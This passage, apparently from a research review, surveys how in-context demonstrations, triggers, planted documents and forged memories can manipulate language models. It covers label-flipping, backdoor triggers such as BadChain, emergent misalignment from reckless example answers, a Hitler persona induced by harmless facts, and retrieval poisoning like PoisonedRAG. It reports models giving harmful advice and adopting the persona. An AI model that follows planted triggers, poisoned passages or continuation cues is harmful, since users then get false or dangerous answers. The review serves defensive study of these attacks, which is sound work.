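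*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers gave six language models (including GPT-3) 16 labelled examples for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy and similar scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes did more damage, such as replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences, which lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tested. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the layout.

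*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged this conclusion with results from 17 datasets. It fitted a straight line,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

and found a slope of about 0.31. Replacing correct labels with random ones in a two-class task makes half of them wrong, which would cost about 15 points at that rate. The average also concealed large differences. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely incorrect labels. Labels made little difference on tasks that the model could hardly do even with correct examples. This may explain some of Min and colleagues' result, since wrong labels can't destroy learning that isn't taking place.

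In a two-class task, random labels are right half the time, so on the log-odds account they cancel out and leave the model with what it learned in training. Labels that are always reversed, by contrast, form a rule that the model can learn. In Jiao and colleagues' tasks, the model has learned nothing in training that it could use instead of the examples.

Halawi and colleagues compared several kinds of error directly. With 40 examples, GPT-J lost the following amounts of accuracy relative to correct labels, averaged over 14 datasets:

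| Labels in the examples | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| All wrong, following one pattern | 28 points |
| Chosen at random | 15 points |
| Half correct, half following the wrong pattern | 12 points |

The number of errors could account for most of the differences in the table. The random set contains fewer errors than the first set because some of its labels are right by chance, so the first two rows don't prove that consistent errors do more harm. The half-correct set has half as many errors as the first set and causes slightly less than half the loss.

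Consistency has a clearer effect on which wrong answer the model gives. In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label implied by the pattern about twice as often after 40 examples as with none. Random labels don't imply any particular wrong answer for a given item. An attacker can therefore use scattered errors to make the model fail, but needs examples that agree with one another to get a specific false answer.

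### Rules that training opposes

A jailbreak tries to make a model follow a rule that conflicts with its training, and flipped labels create a harmless version of the same conflict. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and reversed a growing share of the labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was right 90.3% of the time when all the labels were correct but only 22.5% of the time when all were reversed, so it had largely adopted the opposite rule. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing, so the examples had cancelled out what it knew about the labels without establishing the new rule.

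Training models to follow instructions made them more resistant to reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% with reversed labels, but no version with instruction training fell clearly below guessing. These versions could still learn rules from examples, and they did better than ordinary PaLM when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction training had improved their learning from examples but had strengthened their existing associations even more.

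Training can also undo that resistance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), researchers trained models on tasks in which arbitrary symbols replaced the usual labels. The models became much better at following reversed labels, although no training example had reversed labels. On some datasets they followed the reversed rule much of the time, which instruction-trained models had not done on any dataset.

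More recent open models still tend to follow neither rule consistently. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 92.5% of the time with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% of the time with eight whose labels were reversed. A score near 50% in a two-class task could mean that the model followed each rule about half the time or that it answered at random.

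In a news-classification task with four labels, consistently wrong labels seemed to confuse the model. After eight such examples, it gave the correct topic 44% of the time, the topic implied by the examples 21% of the time and some other topic 35% of the time. The examples had weakened the model's own rule without teaching it the one the examples followed. On one dataset of paired questions, wrongly labelled examples raised accuracy from 41% to 72%, which supports Min and colleagues' view that examples can help by showing what the task looks like, even if their labels are wrong.

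Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also among Jiao and colleagues' models, so the two studies together show how much prior learning can matter. Eight consistent examples did not get it to reverse what it classified as a good review, but when the rule was new, a single contradictory example could mislead models of this kind.

Requests that safety training covers probably resemble the film reviews more than the invented vocabulary. In Anil and colleagues' tests, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer only about 1% of the time or less after eight harmful examples that all agreed. One harmful example among seven harmless ones is unlikely to work better. Rodríguez Salgado did find that one recent unsafe action could sway some models, but those models had an instruction to stay consistent with the record.

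A single planted example is therefore likely to be most dangerous where training gives the model no strong preference, such as which supplier to recommend or which of two similar tools to use. An attacker may care more about influencing these choices than about getting the model to produce openly harmful text. Jiao and colleagues did not test any such choices, but their result is a reason for concern about them.

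### Altered examples

An attacker can poison demonstrations without mislabeling them. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made small changes to the spelling and wording of the examples but left every label and target query unchanged. A search procedure chose the changes that most reduced the probability of the correct answer. An attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong answer to a query it had previously answered correctly.

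When LLaMA-7B sorted encyclopedia entries into categories, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with one example, 91% with four and 98% with eight. On film reviews the gain was smaller, from 42% with one example to 56% with eight. More examples gave the attacker more text to alter, which could explain the increase even if agreement among them had no effect. The altered examples also didn't need to share a rule, because any wrong answer counted as a success.

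Wang and colleagues also searched for altered examples that would work on many queries. In the encyclopedia task, these examples misled the model on 72% of the queries left out of the search. An attacker could therefore poison a stored set of examples without knowing what users will ask, although the search relied on the model's output probabilities.

### Triggers

Other attacks use a trigger, a word or phrase that the attacker pairs with a chosen answer. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes the basic form, in which each poisoned example contains the trigger and has the attacker's label. If the attack works, a query with the trigger gets that label whatever else it contains. Queries without the trigger should get normal answers, which makes the attack hard to notice.

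Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, showed that poisoned examples can work even when every label is correct. In one of their attacks, they added an innocuous sentence to some of the negative film reviews among the examples. The model then tended to classify any review containing that sentence as negative. Four to six of the roughly 10 to 12 examples in each prompt were poisoned, and the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on average across three datasets with OPT models. When none of the examples were poisoned, adding the sentence to a query produced the attacker's label only 1% to 3% of the time on the three models tested, so the poisoned examples were responsible for the effect.

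These examples agree on a rule even though their labels differ. Reviews with the extra sentence are labeled negative, while reviews without it may be labeled negative or positive. The untouched examples are consistent with the attack because they show how the model should behave when the trigger is absent. A defender who looked only for conflicting labels would find nothing wrong.

Agreement on the rule was not enough to make the attack succeed. In every version of the film-review attack, the trigger appeared only in negative examples, yet success varied greatly with the trigger's form and position. The averages below cover five OPT models.

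| Trigger | Position in each text | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | End | 94% |
| Sentence | Start | 19% |
| Sentence | Random | 18% |
| Single rare word | End | 52% |

The drop from 94% to 18% seems to be due to the trigger's distance from the label, which comes right after the text, rather than to its inconsistent position. A trigger that was always at the start did almost as badly as one in a random place. Zhao and colleagues did not test a trigger that sometimes appears with the other label. Such a test would show how much contradiction it takes to make a trigger fail, and Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that even one counterexample might weaken it considerably.

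*BadChain* (2024) describes another case where a perfectly consistent pairing fails. The attack targeted models that solve problems in written steps, using examples that paired a trigger with a changed answer. For arithmetic, the changed answer was the correct one multiplied by 2.1. When the examples also included a reasoning step explaining the change, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4. Without that step, it succeeded at most 18.3% of the time on any of the four models tested.

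The trigger phrase predicted a changed answer equally well in both versions. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about the version without the extra step, it usually replied that the phrase had no significant role. The examples shared a rule, but the model apparently did not recognise it. How easily a model can find a shared rule therefore matters, as well as whether one exists.

The target query also has to resemble the examples, at least in some tasks. *BadChain* moved the trigger from the end of the query to the beginning while leaving it at the end of each example. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 10% on one set of maths problems but stayed at about 100% on true-or-false questions. The examples agreed with one another equally well wherever the trigger appeared in the query, so the drop came from a mismatch between the examples and the query.

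### How many poisoned examples are enough

Zhao and colleagues found that their attack's success rate on film reviews rose quickly with the number of poisoned examples and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. In another version of the attack, the trigger was the wording that introduces the label rather than a sentence in the review. Its success rate started above 80% and approached 100% as they poisoned more examples. In *BadChain*, the success rate against GPT-4 generally rose with the share of poisoned examples on five of the six tasks.

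*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tested an attack on GPT-3.5, which was writing short programs to answer questions about images. Increasing the number of poisoned examples from one of eight to all eight made the attack succeed more often when the trigger was present, but also made the model produce malicious code more often when the trigger was absent. With four of the eight examples poisoned, these rates were 90.5% and 9.5%, respectively.

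One would expect this if the untouched examples help define the rule. When every example contains both the trigger and the malicious code, the model has no evidence that the code depends on the trigger. Examples that all show the same behaviour are therefore poor at teaching a conditional rule. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to include harmless examples, even if they slightly weaken the attack.

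All these experiments varied the number and the share of poisoned examples together, but research on poisoned training data has separated them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that success depended on the number of malicious documents, not on their share of the data. In models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger, while 100 were not. The larger models trained on far more ordinary text, so the same 250 documents were a much smaller share of their data, only 0.00016% for the largest.

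This may not hold for prompts, where examples affect the model without changing its weights. But there is reason to expect something similar for triggers, because an ordinary example without the trigger provides almost no evidence about what should happen when the trigger appears. Adding more of these examples should therefore do little to weaken the pairing, though it could still do so by pushing the poisoned examples further from the query. In attacks without a trigger, harmless examples can count directly against the harmful behaviour, as they seemed to on two of Dai and Patel's models. Dai and Patel's method of fixing the number of harmful examples and adding harmless ones would work equally well for triggers, but none of these prompt attacks used it.

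## When narrow examples change behaviour on unrelated questions

In most in-context attacks, the target query resembles the examples. Answers to harmful requests lead a model to answer another harmful request, and wrong labels on reviews lead it to mislabel another review. But examples can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model learns bad behaviour in one narrow area and then shows it in unrelated ones.

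Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning models such as GPT-4o on code with security flaws also made them give toxic and harmful replies to general questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the training code was secure or when the data presented the flawed code as educational.

Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can have the same effect without training. They explained the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that it grew stronger when they told a model to prioritise the context. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that these prompts present harmful answers in repeated blocks and end with an empty response for the model to fill in. Either the exposure to harmful text or the cue to write more of it could therefore be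 responsible.

### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the harmful answers fixed and changed how the prompt presented them. Each prompt contained eight answers giving either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In one version, the answers were demonstrations, each following a user's question. In the other, they appeared without the questions, as excerpts from documents to consult.

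The researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject and tested each set on 64 questions, which gave 640 replies per condition. The main model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

| Subject of the eight answers | Demonstrations | Documents | Difference |
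|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

The difference was positive for all ten sets in both subjects, but ranged from 11 to 41 points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports. The size of the difference therefore depends a good deal on which examples are used, even when all eight show the same kind of recklessness.

Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical danger, so part of the effect could have been ordinary imitation. The researchers removed every question that touched on finance, risk, health, crime or vulnerable people, and the gap barely changed on the remaining 35. For example, one user felt isolated after moving abroad. The model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home when its prompt contained the demonstrations, but suggested learning some of the language and getting to know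 people when it contained the documents.

The gap was even larger on 35 new questions, ranging from 51 to 68 points across four prompt layouts. These questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits, so the higher rates don't mean the new layouts were more effective.

The automatic judge seems to have undercounted misaligned replies. Two people labelled 320 replies without knowing which condition each came from. Their final labels marked 31% of the replies in the finance demonstrations condition as misaligned, compared with 28% for the judge on the same replies. In a smaller check of the later experiments, a human rater agreed with the judge on all 14 replies it had labelled misaligned and found 20 more that it had missed.

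### An invitation to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed one feature at a time, using the same eight finance answers throughout and 128 replies per version.

| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, ending with an empty response | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
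| Question-and-answer pairs, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format alone had almost no effect, but the instruction to continue had a very large effect and made the documents more effective than the demonstrations. The empty response at the end of the demonstrations probably implies the same instruction. Presenting text as behaviour for the model to continue is called continuation framing.

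An instruction to continue the text raised the misalignment rate only when the documents were harmful. The researchers wrote safe versions of the documents, each within two words of the harmful version's length, and tested both on the 35 unrelated questions. With harmful documents, the instruction raised the rate from 0% to 54.3% in finance and from 1.4% to 54.3% in sports. With safe documents, the rate was 0% with or without the instruction.

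The researchers acknowledge that a model simply following instructions would also do this, since a user who asks it to copy the attitude of reckless advice is asking for a reckless reply. The more informative finding is that the model also gave reckless answers about loneliness and philosophy, when it could have copied the attitude only in answers about money.

Describing a reckless character, with no examples, produced 69% misaligned replies in the finance version and 42% in the sports version, compared with 41% and 23% for the demonstrations. This fits the Bayesian account, since eight reckless answers indicate the character less clearly than a direct statement does.

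The researchers also looked for the combined effect of harmful text and continuation inside gpt-oss-20B, an open model. They found a direction in its internal state that distinguished the combination from the other conditions. But pushing the state along that direction did not produce misaligned replies, and pushing it the other way reduced them no more reliably than pushing it along unrelated directions. The direction may therefore accompany the behaviour without causing it.

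### Assistant turns and tool results

These tests put all the examples in one user message. A further experiment put the harmful answers in real earlier turns of a conversation, either as the assistant's replies or as tool results. It used the 35 new questions and three sets of answers, giving 105 replies per condition.

| Model and subject | Assistant's replies | Assistant's replies, with instruction to continue | Tool results | Tool results, with instruction to continue |
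|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction about equally often whether the harmful text came from the assistant or from a tool. Grok, xAI's model, followed it far less often when the text came from a tool. Grok's difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, partly because the 35 questions counted as only seven independent groups.

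Without the instruction, eight harmful assistant turns had almost no effect on Gemini. This is surprising because demonstrations written into a single message had produced misaligned replies to the same questions 53% to 68% of the time. A new question in an ordinary chat doesn't include the request to continue a pattern that is implied by a list of examples with a blank at the end. An attacker who fakes a short chat history may therefore need to give the model a reason to continue the pattern, at least to affect its answers on unrelated subjects.

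### Which models, and how many examples

Only some models showed the effect. Grok's gap between demonstrations and documents was about 11 points in finance and 12.5 points with examples that stated false beliefs instead of giving dangerous advice. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 6 points with false beliefs and almost none in finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either condition.

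Those three models had only a small screening test of 32 replies per condition. A model that misbehaved 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing no misaligned replies in 32 tries, so the screen rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one somewhat smaller than Grok's. The evidence on older open models is firmer. Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent gap with up to 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

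On Gemini, adding more finance examples eventually weakened the effect. With 2, 4 or 8 examples, about 40% of the coherent replies were misaligned. The rate fell to 27% with 16 examples and 9% with 32, and stayed below 15% with 48 and 64. Refusals increased over the same range.

This decline is the opposite of the steady rise that Anil and colleagues found in 2023's models, and it conflicts with any account in which the effects of agreeing examples simply add up. Gemini, like Llama 3.1, may have learned to refuse long runs of harmful examples. But Liu and colleagues ran this test with one collection of examples, so they can't tell whether the number of examples caused the decline or the later examples were less effective.

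### How widely the behaviour spreads

Prompts and fine-tuning may spread bad behaviour in different ways. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on four open models. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models behaved worst on prompts whose internal representations were close to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75.

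They then gave the original models eight demonstrations of evil replies. Harmfulness no longer fell with distance, and on two models it rose, giving an average correlation of +0.43. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model the general evil persona that a prompt can produce.

The comparison is imperfect because the demonstrations were answers to eight broad questions, not narrow examples such as insecure code. The experiment would be more informative about in-context examples if it had put insecure code in the prompt and measured distance from that code. It still suggests that examples from several subjects can make open models behave badly on a wide range of questions, even though narrow examples had little effect on the open models that Liu and colleagues tested.

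### Retrieved documents and a system message

Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval. They built a collection of documents, half giving harmful advice and half giving safe advice on the same topics, and retrieved eight for each question. On average, about two of the eight were harmful in finance and between three and four in sports.

When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When it presented the same documents as behaviour to follow, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. An application that retrieves past conversations as examples of how to respond could therefore be at much greater risk than one that retrieves the same text as reference material.

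A system message removed the effect in the attacks the researchers tried. One attack told the model directly to continue the harmful pattern, and another falsely claimed authority for the same request. Without a system message, these attacks produced misaligned replies in 40% to 56% of cases. The researchers then added a system message that described the inserted text as untrusted evidence, and left the user message unchanged. None of the 105 replies was misaligned for either attack in either subject.

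In a separate test, Gemini could still use the untrusted text under such messages, correctly extracting a code that appeared only in that text in all 64 trials of every protected condition. But the attacks were fixed in advance, not adapted to the defence. The messages also contained both the source of the text and an instruction with higher priority than the user's, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

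### Agreement without an opposing example

The eight harmful answers agree with one another equally well whether they are presented as demonstrations or as documents, but as documents they had almost no effect. Agreement among the examples is therefore not enough to change the model's behaviour. Something must also lead the model to treat them as a pattern to continue.

It is harder to tell how much agreement adds once the model has such a reason, because every set of demonstrations was uniformly reckless. In one test, Liu and colleagues varied the share of false documents, making all, half or a quarter of them false. But they presented the documents as evidence rather than as demonstrations, and the rate of misaligned replies was below 1% throughout. They also didn't combine finance and sports in one prompt. On the Bayesian account, combining them should make the model reckless on a wider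 range of questions than either subject alone, because general recklessness would explain the examples better than bad judgement about money.

The retrieval study suggests that safe documents may weaken the effect of harmful ones in a mixed set, as harmless examples did on two of Dai and Patel's models. Gemini gave misaligned replies to the 64 general questions about two-thirds of the time when all the finance documents were harmful and the prompt told it to follow them. With retrieved finance documents, most of which were probably safe, it did so 2.7% of the time. Having fewer harmful texts is unlikely to explain a drop this large, since two demonstrations had worked as well as eight.

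However, 40% of the replies in the retrieval condition were too incoherent to count, compared with about 5% when all the documents were harmful. Even with those replies included, only 13% were unsafe. In sports, where nearly half of the retrieved documents were harmful, 11 of 22 coherent replies were misaligned, close to the rate with harmful documents alone. Dilution therefore appeared in only one of the two subjects, and the sports sample is too small to support a conclusion.

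In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues varied the mix more deliberately by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data with different shares of recipes for poisonous fish. The models were more misaligned when a question mentioned fish or the sea than when it didn't. As the share of poisonous recipes grew, the bad behaviour also spread to ordinary questions, especially in GPT-4.1. The models seem to have learned from the other training data that the behaviour belonged to one subject, much as untouched examples help define a trigger in a poisoned prompt. No matching experiment has varied the mix of demonstrations in a prompt and measured the effect on unrelated questions.

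### Harmless facts that identify one person

Examples can agree with one another without showing any bad behaviour. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) filled prompts with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born and what music he liked. The facts were harmless, and none identified him on its own. They then asked the model who it was and, separately, tested how well aligned its answers were on unrelated subjects.

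Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as Hitler after about six facts and did so nearly every time after 15. GPT-4.1's rate levelled off at about 90%. As the models took on the identity, their alignment scores on the unrelated questions fell. GPT-4.1's score fell to between 70 and 80 out of 100. Llama's fell much further, although the researchers give its final score as 20 to 30 in one place and about 53 in another. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74.

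This is the purest case of examples reinforcing one another, because the effect depends on what the facts imply together. The rise in the experiment followed the same S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found for personas whose views appeared directly in the examples.

Betley and colleagues call the fine-tuning version weird generalization. Training on similar facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona, and training on old-fashioned bird names made a model behave like someone from the nineteenth century. Berczi and colleagues tried the bird names in prompts, along with German cities and Israeli dishes, and found essentially no effect with up to 90 examples. Those examples share a theme, but they may not point clearly enough to a character the model has already learned.

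Later work extends the result to more models and personas. Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models and found that the models adopted the persona more than half the time after 3 to 10 facts. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 44 personas on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. With 32 facts, the model took on harmful personas 93% of the time and benign ones 97% of the time. Its average alignment score was 11 for the harmful personas and 90 for the benign ones.

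Facts about Marie Curie agree with one another as well as facts about Stalin do, so agreement determines how firmly the model settles on a person, but the amount of harm that follows depends on who that person is. The alignment figures come from only two questions, about ruling the world and gaining absolute power, to which a tyrant would naturally give alarming answers. Some of the facts also stated the person's name, so the identity results don't rest entirely on inference from separate clues.

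### Contradictory facts and labels

Berczi and colleagues also mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of answers from an ordinary AI assistant, which said, for example, that it had no birthplace. They put tags around only the Hitler facts. Llama answered as Hitler almost every time when the final question had the same tags, but stayed closer to its normal behaviour when the question lacked them. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern.

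Half of the examples contradicted the other half, yet the persona remained almost fully effective because the tags made both identities consistent with a single rule. Contradictory examples may therefore do little to weaken an attack if the model can work out when each kind applies. The researchers did not report results for the same mixture without tags, which would have shown how much unexplained contradiction weakens the persona.

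Tags made a similar difference when the persona came from training. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler only when the tags were present, which it did 60% of the time. They then added ordinary assistant answers to the prompt to counteract this. These answers reduced the rate to zero when they included the tags but raised it to 72% when they didn't, possibly because the untagged answers were further evidence that untagged questions called for an assistant and tagged ones for Hitler.

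### One person or many

A direct test of agreement would keep the number of facts fixed and change only whether they describe the same person. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closest to this. For each of 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Ada Lovelace and a generic Victorian spiritualist, they compared 32 facts about that persona with 32 facts drawn from the other 14.

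The researchers measured the effect with a truth probe, which estimates whether a model treats a statement as true. They compared false statements that Darwin would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, with false statements he would have rejected. They then measured how much more the facts in the prompt raised the probe's scores for the first kind than for the second, relative to a prompt with no facts.

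| Material in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts about the person | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| 32 facts about the other people | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral facts quoted from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

On Llama, facts about assorted historical people had three-quarters as much effect as facts about the right person. Agreement on a single person added only 0.21, less than the difference between neutral facts and biographical facts of any kind. On Qwen, only the matching facts had a positive effect. But the difference in effect between the two sets of neutral facts was larger than that between the matching and mixed facts, so details unrelated to agreement evidently affected the measure.

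Even the small difference on Llama may not be due to agreement, because facts about Darwin are also closer to Victorian beliefs about nature than facts about Herodotus or Richard Nixon are. A set of facts about 32 different Victorian naturalists would be similarly close to those beliefs without describing a single person. The experiment also measured a shift in a probe rather than harmful behaviour, and Sturgeon and colleagues did not report what the models said about their identity after the mixed facts.

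Their behavioural results show that agreement isn't enough here either. With 32 matching facts, Llama adopted the intended identity 50% of the time on average, but the rate was 80% to 100% for more famous characters and zero for more obscure ones. The facts about an obscure person presumably agreed with one another just as well, but they had less effect because the model had no strong representation of that person to adopt.

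### Role-play and its limits

In the same study, facts in a prompt changed what Llama said but, according to the probe, barely changed what it treated as true. Berczi and colleagues likewise describe the in-context effect as largely role-play, in which the model infers which character the user seems to want. A harmful answer given in a role can still do harm, but a model playing a part may be easier to return to its normal behaviour than one that has been changed by training.

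The model may also not adopt the persona. A reader of their post pasted facts about Hitler into a single message and reported that Llama often commented on the person described instead of answering as him. The facts still described one man, and the model apparently recognised roughly what kind of person he was, but it treated them as information about someone else. The report is informal and includes two sample replies, but the behaviour resembles Gemini's response to reckless advice in documents.

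## Planted documents and memories that support one another

In Liu and colleagues' retrieval study, reckless advice had little effect on Gemini when the prompt presented it as evidence. A false factual claim can still do harm under that framing, because a model that treats a document as information can repeat its contents as fact. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to a factual question can therefore succeed without continuation framing, as long as the application retrieves the false claim and the model accepts it.

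Applications that answer questions from a collection of documents generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component turns the question and every document into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then puts the k documents closest to the question into the prompt. Many agents search their memory, a collection of their own notes and records of past tasks, in the same way.

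In both cases the model sees k separate texts and often has little reliable information about who wrote them. If one author writes five pages giving the same answer, the prompt looks much as it would if five people had checked the fact independently. This is false corroboration, in which sources agree without adding independent evidence.

### From one planted passage to five

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested the basic attack on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds five short passages that support it. With five passages retrieved per question, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against Google's PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The planted passages made claims but gave no instructions, so training a model to ignore injected instructions would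 probably do little against this attack. Passages that instructed the model to give the wrong answer succeeded only 62% of the time.

They also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The table gives the success rates for an attacker with no access to the search component.

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
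| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An attack with one planted passage works about half the time, and five agreeing passages roughly double that rate. But each planted passage also replaces an ordinary one, so the increase doesn't show that agreement matters. Studies that vary the fraction of harmful examples have the same limitation.

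*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that attacks like this one work only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. A 48% success rate for one planted passage against four ordinary ones seems to conflict with this, but few of the four may contain the correct answer. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer. If that held independently for each ordinary passage, none of the four would contain the correct answer 24% of the time, and exactly one would 41% of the time, so a single planted passage would outnumber or equal the correct ones in about two-thirds of cases.

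The last two rows of the table come closest to testing what happens when one source contradicts the others. Replacing one of five planted passages with an ordinary one lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 12 points. If only 30% of ordinary passages contain the correct answer and the rest have no effect, those that do would lower it by about 30 points. Under those assumptions, one truthful source would help considerably, but the attack would still succeed more than half the time.

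More recently, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading documents to Gemini Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. Its own online search stayed on, so the planted documents didn't have to displace honest ones. The system adopted the false conclusion in 27% of cases with one document and 54% with three, and a fourth and fifth made little difference. Open-source systems responded about the same regardless of the number. The apparent authority of the source had a larger effect than the number of documents, as the attack's success rate fell from 54% for high-authority sources to 8% for low-authority ones.

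None of these experiments planted passages that contradict one another. A direct test could compare five passages that name Tim Cook with five that each name a different wrong person. The model would almost certainly answer "Tim Cook" less often with the second set, so it would be more informative to measure how often the model still answers correctly. As with poisoned labels, errors that disagree with one another might be enough to make the model fail to answer correctly, even if they don't lead it to a particular wrong answer.

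### Copies that pass for confirmation

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, kept each claim fixed and varied the reports that supported it. They asked four models whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted when given reports from invented news outlets. Each report came from a different outlet, except in the fifth row.

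| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three with different wording | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

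The two small models accepted claims far more readily from three copies of a report than from one. Llama's answers depended on the apparent number of outlets, since it rejected every claim when all three copies came from the same outlet. The outlets had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers depended on differences in wording. An attacker can fake both by inventing outlets and rewriting the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims from a single report, so adding reports that agreed made almost no difference.

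Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims when one ordinary report supported them. It evidently treated the note as a warning, because if it had simply counted the three copies as one source, it would have accepted about as many claims as it did with one report.

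When a lie contradicted phi4's prior knowledge, three copies of it raised acceptance only from 7% to 24%. Prior knowledge similarly limited the effect of reversed labels.

Other studies disagree about how much weight models give to exact repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models discount it heavily. But Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models' preference for credible sources reversed when information from a less credible source was repeated. Rewording may avoid the discount. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support for another.

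False corroboration can also arise among several models. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read the same feed and reached a joint conclusion. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports. The agents could give different explanations that all relied on the same unverified connection, so their agreement added no support for the rumour.

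### Forged precedents in an agent's memory

A forged record of a past task works as a demonstration, and repeating it is a crude way to increase its influence. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack that had to store the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system could stop it just by removing duplicates.

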